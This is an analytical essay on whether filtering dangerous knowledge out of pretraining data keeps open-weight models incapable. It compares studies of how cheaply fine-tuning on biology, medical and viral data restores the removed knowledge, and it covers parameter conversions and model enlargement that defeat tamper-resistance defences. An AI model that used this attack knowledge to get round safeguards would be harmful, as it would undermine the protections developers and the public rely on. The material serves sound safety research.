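A filtered model cannot infer a fact if its training text carries no information about it. Fine-tuning on text that states the fact removes that protection. For an open-weight model, the third premise therefore depends on how much further training restores the missing knowledge and what that training costs. Several teams have measured this since 2025, and their figures appear at first to differ by a factor of thousands.

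### Ten thousand steps

*Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its filtered models on the specialised papers behind the WMDP-Bio test, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. According to the paper, safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

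Filtering came second in only one comparison. Besides fine-tuning, the team tried altering the models' internal activity directly, without changing the parameters. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in ones, so the team suspects that it helped the models exploit shortcuts in the answer options.

Companies also fine-tune open models on their own documents, which can accidentally destroy a safeguard. After equally long training on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' biology scores had not changed, but circuit breaking, which leaves the knowledge in the model, soon stopped working.

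The figure of 305 million tokens marks where the team stopped the attack. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read it as roughly the amount that restores the lost performance, which is a less flattering way to put the same result. On either reading it is a small share of the 550 billion tokens of pretraining:

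$$\frac{305 \times 10^6}{550 \times 10^9} \approx 0.055\%$$

The four fine-tuning runs by Maiwald and colleagues took about 17 hours in total on two H200 processors, a type of data-centre chip. The team estimates that a single full run would take about 10 processor-hours and cost around 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour.

*Deep Ignorance* calls the resistance to fine-tuning "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run several thousand more. Most of the difficulty is in getting started, so a safeguard that lasts ten times as many steps is far less than ten times as hard to defeat.

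### Matching the loss of an unfiltered model

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a different endpoint. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers and counted the tokens each one needed to reach loss parity, which means predicting such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they used the training settings that reached loss parity fastest.

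At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had undergone unlearning needed 13 times fewer fine-tuning tokens to reach parity than a model trained with medical tokens removed. It needed 3 times fewer than a model trained with loss masking and 1.5 times fewer than one trained with document filtering. The unlearned model started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, which fits the evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. The filtered models improved gradually, as a model does when it is learning something new.

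With both filtering and unlearning, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to regain the missing knowledge. This proportion fell faster for unlearning, so the gap between the two methods widened with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine to test whether a developer could do better than leaving the text out. Their filter removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 percent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step on some of the removed documents with the sign of the update reversed, which raised its loss on them. In the training equation given earlier, this amounts to making $m_t$ negative instead of zero. These extra steps added about 2 percent to the computation.

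The table gives the medical text, in millions of tokens, that each model needed to reach loss parity.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

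At the largest model size, recovering the missing knowledge took about 20 times as long after suppression as after filtering alone. General ability barely declined, though ability in biology, the field closest to medicine, declined somewhat more.

This was hard to predict from the models' scores before fine-tuning. At the largest size, the unlearned model scored lowest on medical questions, below even the suppressed one, but it caught up after about a fourteenth of the training. One variant of suppression also looked much stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of its advantage vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a low test score alone whether an inability will survive fine-tuning.

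Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. The shares of pretraining are

$$\frac{0.10 \times 10^6}{20.6 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0005\% \qquad \frac{2.09 \times 10^6}{20.6 \times 10^9} \approx 0.01\%$$

The same calculation for the smallest model gives about 0.006 percent with filtering alone and 0.017 percent with suppression. The share therefore fell as models grew in both cases, as Rathi and Radford had found. With suppression, the number of tokens needed rose fivefold while pretraining grew ninefold. Every model in the study reached parity during Glarou and Jaggi's attack, and they describe the number of tokens needed as small in absolute terms.

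### Why the figures differ so much

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models resisted 305 million training tokens, while 0.10 million were enough to restore the missing knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model. The first figure is about 3,000 times the second, and still more than 100 times larger when each is measured as a share of pretraining. Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as success.

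Loss averages over every token in a text, and most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary scientific prose. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10 tokens in every 100 depend on specialist facts. A filtered model's loss on those 10 is 1.8 higher than an unfiltered model's. If fine-tuning on papers makes it slightly better than the unfiltered model at the other 90, by 0.2 each, the two effects cancel:

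$$10 \times 1.8 - 90 \times 0.2 = 0$$

The model has reached parity but still doesn't know the facts. A question-and-answer test would reveal this, because predicting the surrounding words well can't make up for a wrong answer.

Glarou and Jaggi have evidence that something like this happens. They continued fine-tuning their two largest models until the medical text amounted to 0.08 percent of pretraining, about eight times as much as the suppressed 1,030-million-parameter model had needed to reach parity in loss. Even then, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the model that had only been filtered.

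The fine-tuning text was also closer to the test in the medical studies than in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on papers from one archive and measured loss on other papers from the same archive. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on papers and then tested them on questions written in a quite different form.

Other differences are harder to weigh. The studies covered different subjects and used different filters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest that Glarou and Jaggi trained, and were pretrained on about 27 times as much text. In both cases, the filtered models only had to catch up with unfiltered models that were themselves weak. Catching up with a model that knows a great deal about a subject might take far more text, and none of these experiments tested that.

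The result also depends on the strength of the attack, since a safeguard may hold out for a long time only because the attack was mediocre. Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, searched for the settings that restored the loss with the fewest tokens. *Deep Ignorance* also tuned its attacks, but warns that experiments of this kind "can only offer a lower bound" on how badly a model could behave. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues (2025), in which stronger fine-tuning made other researchers' safeguards substantially less durable than reported.

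The mismatch also affects how filtering compares with safeguards added later. Both studies put document filtering ahead, *Deep Ignorance* by a factor of more than ten and Rathi and Radford by a factor of only 1.5. They compared it with different safeguards and used different tests, so neither number is a general measure of how much better filtering is.

### How far could a strong attacker get?

Researchers look for the point at which a retrained model matches an unfiltered twin, but an attacker would care about what the model can do in the end. OpenAI studied this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

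In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. For biology they trained it with access to a web browser, so the test combined further training with supplied documents, a combination that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. The models still performed worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's closed models, which the company rated below "High" in its framework for dangerous capabilities.

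OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal safety group reviewed the work on the larger model and agreed that it had not reached High in either field, even though the fine-tuning used the company's own training tools. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally raise the biological capabilities of open models.

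This test comes closer than the filtering studies to what an inability argument requires, which is a system that fails the dangerous tasks even after its developers have trained it to do them. The result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about designed inability, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models and not with an otherwise identical model trained on different text. A small model may fail because it lacks some facts or because it is not capable enough to use them, and further training might fix only one of these problems. The company that wanted to release the model also ran the test, using the methods of mid-2025, and later methods may get further with the same parameters.

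### Biological models trained without viral data

Some AI models are trained on protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary language. Their developers often publish the parameters, and several have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution. These models give the clearest test of how well filtering withstands fine-tuning, partly because the missing data are mostly public.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse on them and barely affected performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored almost all of the lost ability. The 3-billion-parameter model needed the most computation, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs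 (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), which Maiwald and colleagues estimate at 47 to 79 dollars of computer time. Restoring the ability by a second measure took about a third as much computation. Fine-tuning made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap it closed.

The compute needed for recovery rose steeply with model size. At 150 million parameters, recovery took less than half an exaFLOP, and the two smallest models had recovered by the first measurement. Maiwald and colleagues also report that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding.

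Part of this conflict comes from measuring fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so a constant number of fine-tuning tokens would be a shrinking share. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share changes only if the number of fine-tuning tokens does. That number grew severalfold between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but the evidence is too coarse to show whether it kept growing after that. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning computation rose by a factor of between 3 and 6, and the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, so the number of tokens changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 1.4. Maiwald and colleagues' explanation is that larger models learn faster from each step but start further behind, because filtering sets them back more.

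They trained each model only once, and for less time than is usual for models of this kind. They expect longer training to widen the gap that filtering creates. Their tests also measure how well a model handles viral proteins, which is quite different from the ability to do harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined Evo 2, an existing model that predicts genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. Some of the missing ability returned after less than one hour of further training on a single H100 processor, and another part took about 29 hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues use, the training would cost between about $3 and $116.

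When fine-tuning restored ability on some viruses, that ability carried over readily to their close relatives and much less to more distant ones, so a broad filter gives more protection than a narrow one. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that their models depended on data from the virus family in question, and they consider this encouraging for efforts to control access to such data. However, even before any fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues could use a simple statistical fit to read some of the supposedly missing information from Evo 2's internal activity, although the filter had kept it out of the model's answers.

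They also caution that the recovered ability was modest and that their results are not evidence of a real-world threat. Maiwald and colleagues did not have to guess the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because they had trained the unfiltered counterparts themselves. In their case, recovery was close to complete.

### The cost of good data

*Deep Ignorance* argues that the main obstacle for an attacker may be data rather than computing. It notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, about 4,000 times the 50 dollars of computing the attack needs. The paper supposes that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, so a dataset of the real material could be even harder to assemble.

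This reply is plausible for weapons, because few people could pick out the right documents, and an attacker without their knowledge might not recognise a good collection. It is much weaker for medicine and proteins, because large public archives already hold what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate for this reason, and note that the omission may not be fair for other kinds of model.

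The 200,000 dollars also paid for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Only the first person has to pay, because once a good collection has leaked or been published, everyone else can copy it for nothing. *Deep Ignorance* also acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it. A rough collection might do nearly as well as an expensive one, or it might do very little.

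If data is the bottleneck, the protection comes largely from the scarcity of that data rather than from anything inside the model. The filter still matters, because without it an attacker wouldn't need the data, but its value depends on what other people publish.

### The barrier as a price

What keeps a filtered model ignorant is therefore a price, with one part for computing and another for data and skill. The computing part is simple to estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb, and the rates that Maiwald and colleagues use come to about 3.30 dollars per exaFLOP. For the suppressed model of Glarou and Jaggi, the number of operations is

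$$2.09 \times 10^6 \times 6 \times 1.03 \times 10^9 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}$$

or 0.013 exaFLOPs, which costs about 4 cents. Filtering alone makes it about a fifth of a cent. These sums leave out the trial runs that go into finding good settings, and small jobs seldom run at full efficiency, but they put the twentyfold improvement in proportion.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining | Computing cost |
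|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million (end of attack) | 0.055% | about $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, filtered | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | about $0.002 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, suppressed | 2.09 million | 0.01% | about $0.04 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion, proteins | under 1.4 billion | under 0.45% | $47–79 |

These amounts are far below a comfortable margin, such as the buffer of 10 percent of the original computation that Buhl and colleagues include in their sketch of a safety case. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about one 180th of that buffer, and Maiwald and colleagues undid their filter with less than a twentieth of it. None of these studies shows that a filtered model would stay ignorant through the whole buffer.

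The cost of restoring a model's missing knowledge can rise or fall. Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining raised that cost twentyfold in the largest model Glarou and Jaggi tried, and larger models cost more to train per token. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But it can fall as computing gets cheaper, as researchers find more efficient ways to fine-tune, or if somebody publishes the right data. When researchers estimate the cost by attacking a model, they may also miss a cheaper method, so the true cost may already be lower than their estimate.

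This matters most for open-weight models. A company that publishes a filtered model can measure what it costs to undo the filtering in the week of release. But the inability has to last as long as anyone keeps a copy, whatever undoing the filtering costs by then.

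## Are there laws of learning that could do the work of physics?

The fourth premise of the argument against designed inability is that no well-characterised law determines when a model's missing knowledge comes back or how much effort that takes. A defender of the analogy with passive safety can reply that learning is more regular than this suggests. Researchers routinely predict how a large model will perform by fitting a curve to the results of smaller ones, and they can use the same kind of curve to measure how far a filter sets a model back.

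### From a straight line to a 7,000-fold slowdown

To find a scaling law, researchers train a family of models and plot loss against training computation. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, which means that the relation is a power law. With $C$ for computation,

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

where $a$ sets the height of the line and $b$ its slope. If $b$ is 0.1, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79. Published laws often add a constant for the part of any text that nobody could predict, which this sketch leaves out.

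In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used the line for unfiltered models as a ruler. They measured a filtered model's loss on medical papers, then read off the line how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The effective slowdown is the computation the filtered model used, divided by that smaller amount. If $L_f$ is the filtered model's loss and $C_{\text{eq}}$ the equivalent computation, then $a\,C_{\text{eq}}^{-b} = L_f$, and

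$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{eq}}} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L(C)}\right)^{1/b}$$

With $b = 0.1$, suppose an unfiltered model had a loss of 2.0 on medical text and a filtered one 2.8. The ratio would be 1.4 and the slowdown $1.4^{10}$, or about 29. If the filtered model's loss were 4.85, the slowdown would be about 7,000. These invented losses give slowdowns close to those Rathi and Radford report at 1.8 billion parameters, which are around 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for removing medical tokens. A loss about 2.4 times as high can produce the larger figure because the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power.

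Both slowdowns grew with scale, because the filtered models' line is less steep. If their loss falls as $C^{-b_f}$, with $b_f$ smaller than $b$, the slowdown grows in proportion to $C^{\,1-b_f/b}$. If the line is half as steep, a hundred times more computation makes the slowdown ten times larger. A developer could reasonably hope that filtering slows the largest models most.

However, the slowdown measures how little medicine a model has learned by release. An attacker can make up that deficit without repeating the pretraining, because a model learns medicine far faster from medical papers than from web pages with the medicine removed. One filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up in loss after fine-tuning on a few millionths as many tokens as it was pretrained on. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of pretraining,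 even though their slowdown was greater. So the clearest regularity about filtering concerns a different quantity from the one in the fourth premise.

### A Doppler coefficient is also measured

The fact that scaling laws are statistical is not enough to set them apart from the laws of nature. Engineers calculate a reactor's Doppler coefficient from measured nuclear data, and their friction formulas contain fitted numbers. Many physical laws began as regularities that were measured and used long before anyone could derive them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists neural scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. It also lists Poiseuille's law, which describes slow flow through a pipe and would apply to a slow-moving cooling loop.

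To be relied on as reactor physics is, the regularities of learning would need the four properties that make reactor physics trustworthy. Its laws stay the same after the plant starts up, they follow from wider theory, their errors and the range of conditions where they hold are known, and results from small tests carry over to large plants.

The mathematics of training is as fixed as gravity, but a scaling law summarises the results of one recipe, meaning a particular network design, training method and training text. A better recipe gives a different scaling law. Loading different fuel into a reactor also changes its Doppler coefficient, but the plant's owner does that under a regulator's supervision. With an open-weight model, the people the safeguard is meant to stop choose the recipe, and they can wait until someone develops a better one.

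Researchers are trying to derive the laws of learning from wider theory. Simon and colleagues argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. They are optimistic mainly because the network, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every parameter at every step. The difficulty is that training is complex. Theorists have solved simplified cases exactly, such as networks with many layers but no nonlinear parts, and have learned a good deal from limits such as infinitely wide networks. But Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays "little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and they list predicting scaling laws among ten open directions. For now, researchers have to measure the slope $b$ for each family of models.

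The emerging theory also favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Such predictions suit a cooling loop fairly well, because the water's behaviour isn't chosen to exploit the loop's weakest point, but they are poorly suited to tampering. An attacker may try dozens of training settings and keep the one that works best, so a law about typical fine-tuning would overestimate the resources an attack needs.

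The errors are hard to pin down because the calculation magnifies them. In the example above, if the slope were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the same loss ratio would give a slowdown of about 1,600 instead of 7,000. There is also a question about where on the line the larger figure lies. Rathi and Radford gave bigger models proportionally more text, so computation grew with the square of model size. A model trained with one 7,000th of the computation of their largest would have about

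$$\frac{1{,}800 \text{ million}}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 21 \text{ million}$$

parameters, and the smallest model in their series had 61 million. Unless they also trained smaller unfiltered models, the 7,000 comes from extending the line beyond its last measured point. The 30-fold figure for document filtering corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters, comfortably inside the series.

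The evidence is also limited to medicine and to models no larger than about one sixty-fifth the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Better estimates of the error would require many tests on many models, but developers publish few of them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss seems to be the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release, and there is little infrastructure for running such tests.

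Engineers use dimensionless groups to apply results from a small cooling loop to a large one. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is a method called μP, which adjusts the size of the training steps to the width of the network so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one. It has a theoretical derivation, and Rathi and Radford used it. But μP transfers only training settings and doesn't predict how much training it takes to restore missing knowledge. The medical and protein experiments give opposite results on whether that amount, as a share of pretraining, rises or falls with model size, so a developer extrapolating to a much larger model would have to choose which result to follow.

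### Software and the missing continuity

An older argument from software engineering casts doubt on extrapolating from tests. An engineer who knows that a steel beam holds ten tonnes and twelve can trust it with eleven, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 12 correctly may still crash on 11. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, attributed this to discontinuities in how digital systems turn inputs into outputs. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a beam fails when an identifiable stress becomes too great. However, Littlewood and Strigini thought a purely physical system of the same complexity might be just as hard to validate.

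Without continuity, confidence has to come from long testing, which brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the big faults had shown up early and the remaining ones were rare.

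In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out how long such testing would take. To find a failure that occurs once in a billion ten-hour missions, NASA would have to run a single copy of the program for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for more than a century. They had little hope of avoiding this testing by deriving a model of programming errors from fundamental laws, because those errors are products of human reasoning, whereas physical breakdowns obey the laws of physics. They also warned that a statistical model that works at moderate reliability may be wrong at very high reliability.

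The point about continuity, taken literally, mostly does not apply to neural networks. Training works only because the loss changes smoothly as the parameters change. Littlewood and Strigini found no identifiable stress in software, but fine-tuning has one, the amount of training text. The filtered models' loss fell gradually as that amount grew, so if someone measures the loss after one million tokens and after three million, the value at two million is probably in between. Unlearned models behave more like the program that crashes on 11, because their loss dropped steeply at the very start. Butler and Finelli's pessimism about theory also applies less here, because a gap in a model's knowledge comes from an explicit update rule and a body of text, not from a mistake in someone's reasoning.

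But the engineer knows more than that the beam responds smoothly to load. She also knows how fast its sag can change with each added tonne, so she can infer that eleven tonnes is safe. Nobody has a comparable, useful limit on how fast a large model's abilities can change during training. Prompts are also made of discrete words, and changing one word can change the answer. Training methods don't lie along a scale either, so the failure of two methods to restore the knowledge is weak evidence that a third will fail.

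The arithmetic of testing carries over almost unchanged. Buhl and colleagues, in their illustrative safety case, wanted the yearly probability of catastrophe to be below one in ten million. To support a probability that low with failed attacks alone, at 95 percent confidence, a red team would need roughly

$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30 \text{ million}$$

attempts with no success. It would also have to draw them at random from everything real attackers might try, which no red team knows how to do. A developer could get away with far fewer tests only by having a theory that connects them.

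### What anyone has proved about tampering

Most formal results so far are about what cannot be guaranteed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observed that no existing method for making open models resist further training had a theoretical guarantee, and they built one that did. It provably slows ordinary fine-tuning, and it left the model's other abilities nearly unchanged. They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, using resources that grow only linearly with the model's size. In one experiment, making the defence a hundred times stronger raised the enlargement needed to defeat it from about fourfold to about tenfold.

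Under fairly standard assumptions, this limit applies to any defence that works only by slowing optimisation. The paper still recommends such defences for protecting a safeguard from accidental damage, but rules them out as security against a capable opponent.

Data filtering mainly leaves the model further from the knowledge, so it fits this class awkwardly. The paper considers distance as a separate defence and doubts that it helps, because a pretrained model is already close to a good solution for most tasks. It also tested one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* alongside nine unlearning and tamper-resistance methods, which were applied to a different model. At the fastest training setting, the filtered model failed after about 126 steps and the others after 20 to 66.

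A second proof, from October 2026, bears directly on filtering. By the data-processing inequality, a model cannot reveal a fact that its training text carried no information about. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model need not be slow to learn the fact.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with one adjustable number, $a$. The input $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model answers $ax$. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$, it always answers 0 and contains no information at all about the right answer. Its loss on any example is

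$$\ell(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and the gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. A single training step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. Any guarantee that relies only on the absence of information has to cover this model too, so it can promise no more than one step of resistance.

A variation shows that a model missing the same information can also fail to learn it. Suppose the model answers $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are adjustable. If it is released with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, it again learns the answer in one step. If it is released with both at zero, both gradients are zero, and this kind of training never changes it. The two models give identical answers and contain equally little information. They differ only in how they respond to training, which asking them questions would not reveal.

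In real models too, two sets of parameters can give the same answer to every prompt but learn at different speeds. If an attacker can easily convert one into the other, a guarantee must hold for the one that learns faster. Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, with three runs of 293 training updates each. They compared the filtered model as published, the same model after a conversion that leaves its answers unchanged, and the unfiltered model.

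| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, converted | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |

They also converted the unfiltered model in the other direction, and it then learned more slowly than the published filtered one. They conclude that the earlier evidence of tamper resistance was an artefact of how the developers happened to represent the model, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

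This somewhat overstates the results. On the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the conversion closed more than half of the gap but left 6 points, with a spread of about 5 points between runs of the converted model. The headline comparison is also between a filtered model prepared for fast learning and an unfiltered one without that preparation, which might learn faster if it were prepared too. And the attack was short, at 293 updates compared with 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiment does show that counting training steps on the published version can overstate how much a filter protects. That is a serious weakness in a property that was supposed to resemble a law. The step count depends on the form in which the model is written, as if a reactor loop's cooling depended on how the plant's drawings were numbered, and it may leave out other things too.

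The proof shows that absent information will not necessarily be slow to return. The data-processing inequality still applies to a model that nobody retrains. The proof doesn't settle whether filtering is useful in practice, and Rosati and colleagues write that it can slow an attack.

### What a result would have to show

A law that could support credit for a filtered open-weight model would have to put a floor under the attacker's cost. Write $C_A$ for what attack $A$ spends to restore a stated ability. The law would give a bound $B$, calculated from facts about the model and its training text, such that

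$$\min_{A} C_A \ge B$$

where the minimum runs over every attack within a stated budget, including methods that nobody has published yet. Most current theory points the other way. The convergence results in the October paper, for example, give a number of steps that is enough for an attack to succeed, and a defender needs a number that is not enough. To get one, someone would have to limit the progress that training can make at every point along every route open to the attacker.

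One such floor does exist, but it is very low. If a model lacks an arbitrary fact, the attacker's text has to supply it, bit for bit. The 868 four-option biology questions that *Deep Ignorance* kept after pruning have answers worth at most two bits each, so the floor for teaching a model all of them is

$$868 \times 2 = 1{,}736 \text{ bits}$$

or 217 bytes, a couple of sentences of plain text. Memorised answers are not the same as a dangerous ability, which might need far more. But nobody has proved how much more, and the distance between 217 bytes and the 305 million tokens of the longest attack in that study is all measured, not derived.

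Regulators do not demand a proof of this kind from reactor designers, so a purely empirical law of recovery could earn some credit, much as Kepler's laws predicted where planets would be before Newton explained them. The law would have to cover the ability that matters, such as planning a laboratory procedure, and not just loss on scientific papers. It would have to hold for more than one subject and still hold after conversions that leave the model's answers unchanged. It would also have to predict a result correctly before anyone measured it. A team could measure how much it takes to recover the ability in filtered models of up to a few billion parameters, publish its prediction for 70 billion with an error band, train that model, and then pay outsiders to try to recover the ability with less.

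## Which replies defend the analogy, and do they hold?

Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the effort needed to restore a model's missing knowledge, and the effort measured so far is small. A defender of the analogy can accept both points and still argue that a filtered model deserves the kind of credit a passive cooling system gets. The argument can rest on how passive safety works, on the conditions that reactors also need, on how chemical engineers remove hazards, or on what a model's structure allows it to do.

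### Nothing has to work on demand

Passive systems get safety credit largely because nothing has to be activated in an emergency. A model's safeguards differ in much the same way. A refusal has to work every time someone asks a dangerous question, and an output filter has to recognise every dangerous answer. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge can try to answer every question without revealing it.

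The difference matters most against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model's refusal fails once in 1,000 attempts and a user rewords the same question 1,000 times. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If the model has no information about the answer, the user gets only 1,000 guesses. *Deep Ignorance* makes a related case for filtering the training data of models that stay on a company's servers. Classifiers that screen prompts can greatly reduce the success of attacks but are unlikely to stop every one, so it helps if the model behind them has little dangerous information to reveal.

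However, passive reactor safety also includes responses that counter a disturbance. More heat drives more coolant flow, and Doppler feedback lowers reactivity as the fuel warms. A filtered model has no comparable response when someone trains it on the missing text. Training pushes hardest where the model's predictions are worst. A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A training step pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, so the push is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. A strong push doesn't guarantee quick learning, which also depends on how the rest of the network responds, but unlike Doppler feedback it acts in the same direction as the disturbance.

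A defender would do better to compare the filtered model to the metal cladding around reactor fuel, which belongs to the most passive of the IAEA's categories and holds without responding to anything. But engineers credit cladding because they know roughly what temperature and pressure it can take. The equivalent figure for a filtered model is the cost of restoring the knowledge, which in the experiments ranged from a fraction of a cent to about a hundred dollars of computing, depending on the attacker's method. So the appeal to function gives a good reason to prefer an ignorant model to one that merely refuses, at least when outsiders can only type prompts, but it doesn't settle how much credit the ignorance deserves.

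### Reactors need the right conditions too

Search tools and fine-tuning can undo a model's ignorance, but a closed valve can also stop natural circulation, and regulators still credit it. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gives two examples of how easily a plant's layout can prevent it. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he explains that the reactor at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that had a serious accident in 1979, sat only a little below its steam generator, and that loops in the pipes filled with steam and blocked the circulation. Later designs can remove heat equal to 25 percent of full power by convection, about four times the decay heat just after shutdown. His other example is a chemical plant that copied an older one exactly, except that its floors were ten feet apart instead of eight, which was enough to stop the convection.

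On this view, a reviewer should judge a filtered model under the conditions its developer maintains, just as a regulator judges a reactor with its valves set correctly. The conditions would be that nobody has changed the parameters, that thieves cannot reach them, and that the model has no search tool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes a claim that assumes nobody will modify the system or steal its weights from a claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The fine-tuning experiments refute the second claim for filtered models, but no passive cooling system would meet that standard either. The standard that Clymer and colleagues set, inability "in any realistic setting", falls between the two. If a company guards its model well, a stranger fine-tuning it may not be a realistic setting. The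 developer's restrictions then look less like a separate control argument and more like part of the inability argument, just as correct valve settings are part of the case for passive cooling.

Engineers call the work of maintaining such conditions configuration control. They record the approved state of the plant, check the plant against the record and review every proposed change. Part of this work is easier for a model than for a reactor, because parameters don't corrode or collect deposits. A developer can also compute a cryptographic hash of the parameter file, a short code that changes if any parameter does, to confirm that the model now running is exactly the one it tested.

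What goes into the model is harder to control. A company can leave out the search tool, but users can still paste documents into their prompts, and a model that ignored them would be of little use. Some companies also sell a service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model without having its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that removed a closed model's protections through such a service, but adds that the same attack is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. A company that sells fine-tuning would therefore have to treat each customer's training data like a change to a reactor plant, screening the data and testing the resulting model again.

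Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a faulty release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, went through the usual stages of risk management and found that all three measures assume the developer stays in control. Publishing the weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later.

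| Condition | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stay as tested | The developer can check | Anyone with a copy can change them |
| No dangerous documents | The developer can omit search tools, but users can paste text | Users can connect any tool or library |
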